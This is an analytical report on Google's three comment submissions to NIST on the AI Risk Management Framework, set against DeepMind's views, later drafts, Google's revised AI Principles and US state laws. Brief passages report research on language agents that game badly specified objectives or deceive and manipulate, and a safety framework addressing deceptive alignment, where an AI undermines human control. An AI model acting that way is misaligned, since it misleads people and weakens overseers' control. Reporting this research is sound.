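# Google's Comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

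## How NIST wrote the framework and what Google submitted

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to identifying and handling the risks of artificial intelligence, written for organisations that build or use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 after eighteen months of public consultation. Google submitted written comments at three points during the consultation, and NIST posted them on its website with those of other companies, campaign groups, universities, government bodies and private citizens. NIST also published its drafts, so readers can compare Google's requests with the text that followed.

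### An order from Congress

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and measurement is still central to its work. It began testing automated fingerprint systems in the 1960s and now evaluates face recognition, speaker recognition and computer vision. Tabassi called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her testimony to Congress as head of the agency's AI programme. It does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them. Organisations choose whether to use its documents, and many have used its earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy.

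Congress ordered NIST to write a framework for AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of that winter's defence authorisation act. The relevant section is now in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. It gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and required periodic updates afterwards. The framework had to offer standards and practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It also had to include case studies and set common definitions for terms such as explainability, safety, privacy, fairness and bias. Congress also told NIST to align the framework with international standards "as appropriate", to draw on industry best practice, and not to require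 anyone to use a particular product.

Two of Google's recurring themes were that the framework should be voluntary and that it should fit with international standards. Both were already in the statute before Google first wrote to NIST, so finding either one in a later draft is poor evidence that Google put it there.

Congress and the administration wanted the framework for both protective and commercial reasons, according to official statements at the time. In its July 2021 announcement, NIST tied the work to the direction from Congress and to an earlier executive order on American leadership in AI. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said in the announcement that the framework could make a critical difference to whether new AI technologies were competitive in the marketplace. The reasoning was that people would not adopt systems they did not trust, and that a common method for managing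 risk would help earn that trust.

Because the framework is voluntary, an organisation can ignore it or adopt only half of it, and NIST can do nothing to stop that. But state legislatures have since begun to attach consequences to the framework, as Fryc describes in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of American law for the Future of Privacy Forum. Texas gives a legal defence to developers and deployers (organisations that put a system to use) that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether, and how far, they incorporate national and international standards. Colorado went further and required deployers to run a risk programme aligned with NIST's framework or an equivalent, though a state working group has since proposed removing the references to outside standards.

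Fryc also argues that courts are coming to treat the framework as a baseline for reasonable care. The evidence for this is thinner, because the negligence rulings quoted in support date from 2000 and 2012 and concern industry standards and advisory guidelines in general. All of these developments came after Google sent its comments, and in each case a legislature or court gives the framework its force, while NIST still enforces nothing.

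### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST put out four texts for comment before it settled on version 1.0. The first of them was only a list of questions.

| Text | Published | Comments closed | Workshop | Entries on NIST's posted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 19–21 October 2021 | 106 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | none | no list found |
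| First draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 29–31 March 2022 | about 90 |
| Second draft | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 18–19 October 2022 | about 76 |
| Version 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | | | |

NIST published the request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices. It asked the public twelve questions. The first was about the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, and the last was about whether the framework should cover governance issues such as monitoring and redress. NIST initially allowed three weeks for answers. On 24 August, five days after the deadline, a second notice extended it to mid-September.

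The extension made a large difference to the response. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists 106 entries, more than forty of them dated the day of the new deadline. The number of separate respondents is slightly lower, because one trade association appears twice and NIST took down one comment at its sender's request. Respondents include Microsoft, IBM, NASA, the American Hospital Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and the civil-rights group Color of Change. The list is alphabetical, and Google is number 49.

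NIST summarised the answers for its first workshop, a three-day online meeting in October 2021. The first day covered the need for a framework, the second covered what "trustworthy" should mean and how to measure it, and the third covered the structure of the document. According to the agenda (NIST, 2021), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft moderated a panel on technical characteristics on the second morning, and Jen Gennai of Google moderated the panel on governance later that day.

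The concept paper followed in December and outlined the intended approach. NIST released the full first draft in March 2022, in the same week as a separate publication on bias in AI, and set aside the third day of its second workshop for bias. In August it released the second draft with a draft Playbook, a companion guide suggesting actions an organisation might take to meet each part of the framework. In the covering note to reviewers, which the consultancy Avanade (2022) reproduced in its own comments, NIST promised to publish every comment and invited further feedback at the October workshop, nearly three weeks after the written deadline.

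Version 1.0 therefore came out 25 days after the statute's two-year deadline. *AI RMF Development* (2021), NIST's own chronology, lists several companion documents released with it, including a roadmap for further work and "crosswalks" that match the framework to other standards. The first complete Playbook followed on 30 March 2023.

NIST also received input beyond the comments it posted. On its public engagement page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency describes approaching AI practitioners directly and encouraging input "either formally or informally", and states that it considered all suggestions. There is mostly no public record of what companies' staff said in workshops, calls and meetings, so Google may have contributed more than its written submissions show.

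Google was one of many commenters on the drafts. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about ninety entries, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mozilla, Kaiser Permanente and Germany's federal office for information security. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* adds Amazon Web Services, Hugging Face, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Many of these commenters wrote about the same passages, so a change that matches a request from Google may also match requests from a dozen others.

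### The two parts of the framework

NIST's finished framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), has two parts. The first explains what NIST means by AI risk, whom the framework is for, and what makes an AI system trustworthy. It lists seven characteristics that a system should have. The system should be safe, valid and reliable, explainable and interpretable, secure and resilient, and transparent and accountable. It should also protect people's privacy ("privacy-enhanced", in NIST's term) and be fair, with harmful bias managed. Much of Google's commentary concerns these terms, their definitions, and what an organisation should do when two characteristics conflict.

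The second part contains the Core, which divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers organisation-wide policies, responsibilities and habits, and applies across the other three. Under Map, an organisation identifies what a system is for, where people will use it and what could go wrong there. Under Measure, it tests and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides which to deal with first and deals with them.

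Each function divides into categories and then into numbered outcomes. For example, MAP 3.3, the third outcome in the third category under Map, is that the organisation has specified and documented the system's intended application, taking account of the context and the type of system. The outcomes describe a result without prescribing how to achieve it, so a hospital and a bank could both meet MAP 3.3 with quite different paperwork. Because the outcomes are short, changing a single word can change an outcome's meaning, and several of Google's later edits change only one word.

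### Three submissions from Google

Google's first submission is a ten-page letter dated 30 August 2021, eleven days after the original deadline and about two weeks before the extended one. William Carter, who gave his title as Global Policy Lead, Responsible AI, emailed it to NIST that afternoon. The letter from Google (2021) answers the twelve questions in order and has 35 footnotes, many of them links to the company's own principles and tools. It supports a voluntary framework and prefers self-regulation and co-regulation to new general rules. NIST's website has a second copy of the letter as an attachment, Google's *Request for Information* (2021), so the two files are a single submission.

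The second, Google's *Request for Information* (2022), kept the old title although it responds to the first draft of the framework. The five-page letter is dated 29 April 2022, the day comments closed, and no individual signed it. The first letter had answered general questions, but this one commented on the draft itself and grouped its suggestions under five headings, from the definitions of terms to the fit with other standards.

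Google responded to the second draft with a table rather than a letter. The table has 26 numbered comments over five pages, most of them with replacement wording, and lists the company as the submitter without naming an individual. It is undated, and the deadline in its header, 1 October 2021, is left over from a comment template that NIST had made for a different publication, on security controls. The comments quote the second draft, so Google cannot have written them before August 2022. NIST posted its list of second-draft comments on 8 November 2022 and last changed it on 1 December, so Google must have submitted the table by then.

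Kathy Meier-Hellstern, who worked at Google, co-wrote *Response to the Second Draft* (Danks and Meier-Hellstern, 2022). The document presents the comments of two bodies that represent computing researchers, so it does not count as a fourth submission from Google.

### The concept paper and DeepMind

No Google comment on the December 2021 concept paper has been found on NIST's pages, where the earliest Google submission is its August 2021 response. Google may still have sent one, since NIST (2021) asked for comments by email and did not promise to publish them, as it did with the second draft. No posted list of comments on the concept paper from anyone has been found.

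Other organisations did reply, and the evidence is mostly on their own websites. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published its letter of 25 January 2022 as *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022). A group of Cambridge researchers published theirs as CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. A third reply is known only because its senders mentioned it later, in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022). If a company emailed its comments and did not publish them itself, there would be no visible record of them today.

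DeepMind seems to be such a case. The London AI laboratory was then a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent, and dealt with NIST independently. In its letter on the second draft, *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, DeepMind mentions having sent feedback on both the concept paper and the first draft. Neither submission is on a posted list, although NIST did post one for the first draft. A company's absence from a list therefore does not prove that it sent no comments.

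DeepMind's comments cannot fill the gap in Google's either, because the first footnote of DeepMind's *Request for Information* (2021) states that the company was writing "on behalf of DeepMind, and not on behalf of Google" or any other part of Alphabet. DeepMind did describe its ethical principles as in line with Google's, and both companies wanted NIST to build on the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). But DeepMind was more willing to see the voluntary guidance as a first stage. In its letter on the second draft, it wrote that such norms could, if needed, "mature into regulatory requirements" at the appropriate time.

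Google and DeepMind also reacted differently to one of the second draft's main additions, an emphasis on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's name for the checks made on an AI system. DeepMind called the addition a positive development and asked for more attention to the design stage that comes before the checks. Google called the framing "fundamentally incorrect" and complained that TEVV left out work such as formulating the problem and choosing the data. This complaint was close to DeepMind's reservation.

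## The request for information: Google's case for a voluntary framework

Asked about the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, Google replied in its August 2021 letter that the risks vary greatly because people use AI for so many purposes in so many industries. It said that there were few widely accepted metrics for comparing the risks and benefits of AI systems, and that companies could rarely eliminate a risk completely even when they could measure it. Google also doubted that "static regulation" could keep up with such a quickly changing technology. It concluded that "self- and co-regulatory approaches" were the most effective and practical way to deal with "a number of" AI problems, within the limits of existing sector-specific law.

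Google did not define self-regulation or co-regulation. Under self-regulation, a company or an industry writes its own rules and polices its own compliance. Under co-regulation, government and industry share the work. Typically, a law sets the goal, industry bodies write detailed standards for meeting it, and a public authority can step in if they fail. NIST's framework falls between the two, because a public agency wrote it but each company decides whether to follow it and checks its own compliance.

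Google supported a voluntary framework but did not oppose all regulation. Its comments to an earlier NIST consultation, *Request for Information (RFI): Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan* (2019), described how general standards and sector rules could work together. NIST could define forms and levels of explainability for AI systems, and other agencies could decide which level a particular application needed. A medical device would probably need more explanation than a shop's product recommendations.

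The premises of the 2021 letter do not fully support its case for a voluntary framework. If risks vary by application, medicine and lending need different rules, but those rules could still be binding. The shortage of metrics hampers a company checking itself as much as a regulator checking the company. Google's point that rules become outdated is stronger, since legislatures are slow to amend statutes, but lawmakers can put a general duty in the statute and leave the details to standards that experts update, which is a form of co-regulation. Google also noted that NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks had been well received, but it gave no evidence that they or any other voluntary scheme had reduced harm.

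### Comparing AI with current practice

Google's letter also argued from opportunity cost, the benefits given up by not using an AI system. Some applications that people call high-risk are also highly valuable, such as tools for detecting serious disease. If an imperfect system performs better than current practice at a life-saving task, Google wrote, "it may be irresponsible to not use the AI system". The company wanted organisations to compare AI with existing methods, including human judgement, and not with an ideal of zero risk.

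This principle is reasonable, because a standard that no doctor could meet would keep out systems that save lives. Google also made it conditional on someone having shown that the system performs better, which is difficult to do.

Suppose that a clinic's doctors miss 10 of every 100 cancers in the scans they read, and an AI system misses 7. The clinic also needs to know how many healthy patients each method would send for unnecessary biopsies, and whether the system's misses fall mostly on one group of patients. It needs results from its own patients too, because a system can do well in one setting and badly in another. In 2019, Google gave the example of a speech recognition system trained on American adults, which might serve adults fairly but fail to recognise teenagers' slang. Besides choosing between its doctors and the system, the clinic could have doctors read the scans with the system's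 help, or wait for a better system.

Even with all this evidence, people may disagree about which outcome is better. In its 2019 comments, Google asked whether a lender is fairer when it lends to two groups at the same rate or in proportion to each group's repayment rate, a question that more data would not settle. The lack of accepted metrics, which Google cited as a reason for flexibility, therefore also makes its proposed comparison harder to make. NIST acknowledged the problem in version 1.0, which lists the need for a human baseline among the challenges of measuring AI risk.

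Google also left unclear who would make the comparison. It expected industry, academia and civil society, "along with others", to provide balanced and fact-based analyses, but did not say who would decide. The developer knows the system best but profits from selling it. The deployer has the data on results, but may have already paid for the system and be reluctant to find fault with it. A regulator has neither of these interests, and in medicine the Food and Drug Administration already weighs the benefits of many devices against their risks. Where no agency reviews a product before sale, as with most hiring software, a voluntary framework leaves the decision to the companies.

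Google also claimed that, given AI's promise, "our biggest risk would be not encouraging the responsible use of AI". To support this, it needed to compare the harm AI might do with the benefits people might lose by holding back, and it estimated neither. The claim is also hard to dispute as worded, because almost no one opposes responsible use. People disagree about which uses are responsible and who should check. Elsewhere in the same answer, Google asked NIST to focus on risks "that can be effectively estimated and mitigated", but the harm to society from using too little AI is not easy to estimate.

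### DeepMind's answer

DeepMind replied to the same questions in September 2021 and shared several of Google's premises. It wrote that no AI system would be completely free of risk and that people had to weigh risks against benefits. It also wanted a framework that could adapt as the technology changed. But its requests addressed some of the problems that Google's argument did not resolve.

DeepMind wanted technical benchmarks to measure qualities such as safety and fairness. Separately, it wanted AI actors (the OECD's term for the people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's life cycle) to set thresholds for what counts as "trustworthy enough" to deploy. Benchmarks measure how often a system fails, but deciding how much failure is acceptable takes judgement. Google's comparison with current practice sets no minimum threshold, so a system could pass by beating a very poor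 alternative. DeepMind also wanted organisations to involve the groups most at risk when setting thresholds, but it left the final decision with the organisations that build and use AI.

DeepMind also asked NIST to encourage ethical review at the research stage. Bias can enter when researchers frame a problem or label data, long before there is a product to test, and some remedies are available only during research. Google described a similar internal review of research proposals but did not ask NIST to recommend one to others.

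The two companies differed most over longer-term risks. DeepMind wanted organisations to consider the dangers of more capable future systems, even though these were uncertain and hard to analyse. Its researchers had recently examined how language-based agents might exploit badly specified objectives or produce deceptive and manipulative language. Google's letter proposed limiting the framework to risks that organisations could effectively estimate, which would have covered little of this work.

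Google's policy later moved towards DeepMind's view. By February 2025, after the two companies' AI research had merged into Google DeepMind, Google's *Responsible AI* announced an updated safety framework for its most advanced models. The framework included a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

### What Google wanted in the framework

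Google's practical requests were less contentious. It suggested that NIST model the AI framework on its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks and explain how organisations could use all three together. Google wanted NIST to build on OECD and ISO work because common standards would help AI products work together across borders. It warned that fragmented rules could slow development and keep new products out of some countries.

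Google also supported including governance in the framework: clear accountability, continued monitoring after release, and ways for people to give feedback and raise problems. It added that AI from organisations with strong governance would generally pose less risk. This claim is plausible, but Google offered no evidence for it, and it favours large companies that can afford dedicated review teams.

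Version 1.0 has most of these features, including a governance function and a layout like the cybersecurity framework's. But this is weak evidence of Google's influence, since the statute already called for international alignment and NIST had itself asked about governance.

Google also suggested that certification to international standards could help companies demonstrate compliance with the law. An independent auditor would check an organisation against a published standard, and regulators could accept the certificate instead of doing another assessment. Google cited the European Commission's draft AI Act as an example. This is the clearest case of co-regulation in the letter, and it depends on a binding law, because a certificate saves a company legal work only if the company has legal requirements to meet. NIST did not create a certification scheme for its framework.

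### The AI Principles as evidence

Google cited its own practices as an example of how a company could manage AI responsibly. It had published its AI Principles in 2018, and a central team reviewed research and products against them, consulting specialists in fairness, security, privacy and human rights. Google told NIST that the principles included "four applications that we will never pursue".

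In the original 2018 post, Google had promised not to design or deploy AI for:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- purposes that contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

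Google's description to NIST was firmer than the policy itself. The post said "will not" rather than "never", and it promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The letter gave mass surveillance and human rights violations as examples of excluded uses but did not mention weapons. It also did not say how many projects the review team had changed or stopped, so NIST could not tell from the letter how much the principles restrained the company.

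On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles. The current text, Google's *AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It has no list of excluded applications, but it commits the company to human oversight and to aligning its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also supports development where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google used to reject some uses in advance, but its staff now weigh each project's benefits against its risks, much as the 2021 letter had recommended.

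James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, gave the company's reasons in the accompanying post. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common principles of their own. They also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

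The post did not mention that the four exclusions had gone. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune (2025). Two weeks later, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) released a letter in which Edward Markey and two other US senators criticised the omission and asked Google to explain its reasons. They also asked whether the company was developing weapons.

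Human rights groups treated the change as evidence against self-regulation in general. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines could not replace enforceable law if an industry leader could suddenly abandon its own prohibitions. Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) called for binding rules and referred to a "facade of self-regulation". Human Rights Watch saw some value in the old principles because employees could cite them when objecting to a project, though it was unclear how closely Google had followed them.

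The revision is consistent with Google's 2021 comments to NIST, which praised self-regulation because companies could change their rules as circumstances changed. But that flexibility lets a company loosen its rules as easily as tighten them, and people who relied on the old promise had no vote on the change and no legal remedy. Google (2026) later said the update reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

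Employees objected to at least one later military contract, although they could no longer cite the exclusion of weapons. More than 600 of them urged Google's chief executive to reject a classified agreement with the Pentagon, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). The agreement reportedly allowed use for "any lawful government purpose", and Google's president of global affairs defended it.

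Google's February 2025 post also said it now based its annual Responsible AI Progress Report on NIST's framework. The framework does not forbid any application, so it is not a substitute for the four exclusions. A company developing an autonomous weapon could still follow the framework by mapping, measuring and managing the weapon's risks.

### "Voluntary" in state law

Legislatures also change their minds, and Colorado's did so before its AI law had any practical effect. The state's 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

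NIST's framework mattered under that act partly because of an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability for a violation by proving certain facts. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, the company had to discover and correct the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to comply with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with another recognised framework. This was close to what Google had suggested in 2021, since a company could receive some legal benefit for showing that it met a published standard.

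Colorado never implemented the act, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) noted in *A view from DC* for the privacy association IAPP. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the legislature removed the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care.

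The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor any AI risk framework. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to explain the technology's role, and the person can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must describe the system's intended uses and known limitations to deployers. A company that has met MAP 3.3 in NIST's framework will already have documented the intended use, but the act gives it no legal credit for following the framework.

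On 6 October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law issued draft rules and said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise did not bind future enforcement. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations.

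The defence that Fryc describes took effect in Texas on 1 January 2026, so companies there now have a legal reason to adopt a framework that is still voluntary.

### Google's later statements

Google has since used the framework to describe its own work. In its February 2025 progress report, Google (2025) wrote that its approach to governance "reflects key concepts in industry guidelines like the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". This is a looser connection than in the accompanying post, which described the report as "based on" the framework. The phrase "industry guidelines" is also odd, since NIST is a government agency.

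Google also reports on its practices to the OECD under a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. In its 2025 report, the company linked to NIST's framework and said it identifies risks through "mapping" before assessing its most advanced models. Taking part fits Google's 2021 preference for international norms based on voluntary standards.

These documents are weaker evidence of Google's views on legislation than a comment on a bill would be. So is a statement to the US Senate in which Doshi, a Google executive, explained how the company identifies possible harms early in the development of generative AI products. Google has more visibly continued to argue that not using AI has downsides. On its public policy site, it writes that people associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, but that it sees improving people's lives and addressing social and scientific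 challenges as part of that responsibility too.

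## The first draft: Google on classifying risks and dividing responsibility

In its letter of 29 April 2022, Google called NIST's first draft "a useful starting point" and said that the draft's four functions fitted its own approach to governance. Google objected mainly to how NIST had sorted the qualities of a trustworthy system, to gaps in NIST's account of who is responsible for what, and to a sentence about fairness.

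### Three classes become seven characteristics

NIST had sorted twelve qualities into three classes. Technical characteristics were those that designers and developers could control directly and measure with standard tests. Socio-technical characteristics depended on how people use and perceive a system, and NIST wrote that no automated process could yet measure them. Guiding principles were broader social norms and values. In the second draft, NIST dropped the classes and regrouped the qualities into seven characteristics.

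| Class in the first draft | Quality | Characteristic in the second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Valid and reliable |
| Technical | Resilience or machine-learning security | Secure and resilient |
| Socio-technical | Explainability, interpretability | Explainable and interpretable |
| Socio-technical | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Socio-technical | Safety | Safe |
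| Socio-technical | Managing bias | Fair, with bias managed |
| Guiding principle | Fairness | Fair, with bias managed |
| Guiding principle | Accountability, transparency | Transparent and accountable |

Google found NIST's classes "somewhat confusing" because every quality has both technical and human parts. NIST classed security as technical, but security often depends on deployment decisions and users' behaviour as well as on the model. NIST classed interpretability as socio-technical, although engineers use the term for technical methods of working out how a model connects inputs to outputs.

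The security example supports Google's objection, but the interpretability example reflects a disagreement about what "interpretability" means. NIST used "explainability" for the mechanisms inside a model and "interpretability" for what an output means to the person using it. If a bank's system scores a loan applicant, explainability concerns how the model combined income and debts into a score, and interpretability concerns what the score implies for the loan decision. Google used "interpretability" to mean something close to NIST's "explainability". NIST kept its distinction in both later texts.

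NIST's first draft also contained evidence for Google's view. NIST wrote that the acceptable threshold for accuracy was "highly context-dependent", so even a technical quality needed human judgement. The classes did tell organisations which qualities they could test by machine. In the second draft, NIST instead told organisations to use human judgement when choosing metrics and thresholds for all seven characteristics. In version 1.0, NIST stated that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes".

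This is very close to what Google had argued, but others had made similar points. The researchers at UC Berkeley had called the split between technical and socio-technical risks "problematic" a day earlier, and asked why NIST had chosen only three guiding principles. Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) said in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* that the choice of principles seemed arbitrary.

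Google also asked NIST to replace "accuracy" with a word such as "correctness" or "usefulness", because accuracy has a specific technical meaning. In machine learning it usually means the share of a system's answers that are right, which can be misleading. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a system that labels every patient healthy is 99 per cent accurate but misses all 10 who are sick. "Correctness" has the same problem, since the system is correct 99 per cent of the time, and "usefulness" depends on who is using the system and why.

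In the second draft, NIST kept the word "accuracy" instead of adopting Google's new term. It defined accuracy, following an ISO standard, as how close results are to the true or accepted values. Google had asked more generally for definitions from existing standards. Both drafts also pointed organisations to measures such as the false negative rate, which would show that the disease test was useless.

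Google had more success with cross-references. It suggested citing NIST's Privacy Framework where the draft discussed privacy, and aligning the text with ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. In the second draft, NIST cited the Privacy Framework and adapted part of the draft's account of risk from ISO 31000. Google also suggested MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, but NIST did not include it. MLPerf mainly measures speed, so it would have done little to help organisations assess harm.

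### Developers and deployers

The first draft divided the people concerned with AI risk into four groups: those who build, buy or deploy a system; those who operate or evaluate it; outside bodies such as standards organisations and campaign groups; and the general public. Google wrote that NIST's diagram of these groups was "silent or ambiguous" about how they depend on one another. A deployer may need the developer's documentation to measure risk, and the developer often cannot get the operational data needed to monitor a system that another organisation runs.

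A further difficulty is general-purpose AI, which has many possible uses, including some its developer did not plan. Google pointed out that modifying such a system "could create a different risk classification". The phrase fits the law that the European Commission had proposed better than it fits NIST's framework, which has no fixed risk classes. Brown (2021) noted in the Future of Life Institute's response to the request for information that the Commission's proposal relied heavily on a system's use to decide whether it was high-risk.

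Suppose a developer sells a language model that summarises and sorts documents. A software firm trains it further on past hiring decisions so that it ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the new system. The model now affects people's livelihoods, although the developer may have tested it only on office paperwork. After a year, it emerges that the system has been ranking people with career gaps, many of them mothers, near the bottom.

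Each company knows part of what went wrong. The developer knows what data it used for the original model and what weaknesses it found. The software firm knows which hiring decisions it added. The employer knows who applied and who got an interview, and may be the only one that can see the pattern. The developer could sensibly document the model's limits and untested uses, the software firm could test the ranking for bias before selling it, and the employer could keep records and report problems back. This division would be consistent with Google's letter, but Google only asked NIST to clarify responsibilities and did not propose how to assign them.

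The points Google stressed suit developers of general-purpose models, such as Google. A developer that cannot see how customers use its model has a good reason to leave the monitoring to them, but how much it can see depends partly on its own choices. If it runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to study how customers use it, within the limits of contracts and privacy law. It can also require customers to report problems, or forbid certain uses. It has much less control once customers run the model on their own computers.

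Some flaws are also easier to fix at the source. Schuett and Anderljung warned that the harmful properties of a foundation model, a large model that others adapt for different purposes, could spread to many applications. If a thousand employers use products built on the same flawed model, it makes more sense for the developer to correct the flaw once than for each employer to discover it.

Brown agreed that developers could not foresee every use of a general-purpose system, but he wanted NIST to prescribe ways to red-team such systems, that is, to search deliberately for failures and misuses. UC Berkeley suggested distinguishing "upstream developers", such as OpenAI with its GPT-3 model, from the "downstream developers" that build applications on their models. In the hiring example, this would separate the original developer from the software firm.

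In the second draft, NIST replaced the four groups with the OECD's AI actors. Schuett and Anderljung had recommended aligning the framework with the OECD's work. Google had asked for definitions from international standards and had suggested ISO 31000's definition of a stakeholder, which includes anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are. The OECD's term covers only those with an active role, so it does not obviously include a rejected job applicant. NIST added an appendix that described the tasks of designers, developers, deployers, operators, buyers and outside suppliers, among others, and listed affected individuals and communities separately.

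In version 1.0, NIST came very close to Google's point about missing data when it wrote that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used". But it also wrote that all parties should manage risk in the systems they develop, deploy or use. The three companies in the hiring example could each find relevant tasks in version 1.0, but it would not settle which of them had to fix the ranking.

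### Harm in a system's existence

The sharpest disagreement was over a sentence in the first draft's section on fairness. NIST wrote that even when a system satisfies demographic parity and other measures of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". Demographic parity means that a system gives a favourable result to the same share of each group, such as approving 60 per cent of both male and female loan applicants. Google called the claim misleading and said that harm comes from how people design, deploy and use a system. It gave the example of facial recognition, which carries very different risks when used to unlock a phone than when used to track criminal suspects.

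NIST gave no example, but a strong one would be a system built to identify members of a persecuted religious minority on street cameras. Engineers could make it fairer, with equal accuracy for men and women or for old and young, but its purpose would still be harmful and the persecution would only become more efficient. The system might even do harm before the police used it against anyone, if people who knew about the cameras stopped going to their place of worship.

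The right decision in such a case is not to build the system. NIST had acknowledged elsewhere in the first draft that the question for some systems was whether to design, develop or deploy them "at all". In January, the Future of Life Institute (2022) had similarly argued that NIST should acknowledge that some applications might be unacceptable however a company mitigated their risks. The applications that concerned it included cyber weapons and AI-powered hacking tools.

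Google's position is more practical because a company can investigate who will use a system, where and for what purpose. Reading that a system's existence may be harmful does not help the company recognise such a system or decide what to change. Google's approach also avoids condemning a whole technique because of its worst application. Even the surveillance system does harm because people chose its purpose and installed the cameras. NIST's sentence was also oddly placed under fairness, since a system can harm everyone equally without being unfair.

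Google's and NIST's positions are closer than they look. Google included design among the causes of harm, and if design covers a system's purpose, a company can conclude that a design is too harmful to build. Google had told NIST in 2021 that it would never pursue some applications. Its facial recognition example does not refute NIST's claim, because facial recognition is a technique, and a phone lock and a police tracking network are separate systems that use it. NIST had also claimed only that harm "sometimes" came from a system's existence.

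NIST removed the sentence from the second draft. In the new overview, NIST wrote that AI systems "are not inherently bad or risky" and that context often determines whether they do harm. This was close to Google's view. The consultancy Avanade objected in a margin note that a system trained on harmful data would be bad in any context. NIST left the new sentence out of version 1.0. In both texts, organisations still use the Map function to decide whether to go ahead with a system.

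Google also wanted more practical guidance on fairness. NIST had called the absence of harmful bias necessary for fairness, which suggested it was not sufficient, but had not said what else an organisation should check. In the second draft, NIST gave the example of a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups but that people with disabilities cannot use. NIST did not provide a method for evaluating fairness.

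Google recommended two ISO documents as a starting point, one on bias and one on ethical and societal concerns. NIST cited the second in version 1.0, though for its definitions of sustainability and professional responsibility.

NIST is revising version 1.0, so the passages on fairness may change again. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

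### Trade-offs between characteristics

Google asked NIST to acknowledge that improving one quality of a system can worsen another. Its main example was the choice between simple models and deep neural networks. A decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of questions, is easier to explain than a neural network, but simple models are often less accurate and can be less resilient. Google added, citing NIST's publication on bias, that simple models can worsen unfair bias because they make restrictive assumptions about the data.

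For example, a bank's simple credit model might lower everyone's score for gaps in income. That could work for most salaried workers but misjudge seasonal farm workers, who have a gap every year and still repay their loans. A neural network could learn the exception if its training data included enough of these workers, but the bank might then struggle to explain its decisions. The bank wouldn't know how much accuracy it would gain until it built and tested both models, and Google gave no figures.

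Google wanted the framework to let organisations decide how to balance such qualities for each product. The case for this flexibility is that the right balance depends on the use, as Google had argued about explainability in 2019. Google also suggested that NIST draw on industry, academia and civil society to offer guidance on identifying and balancing trade-offs.

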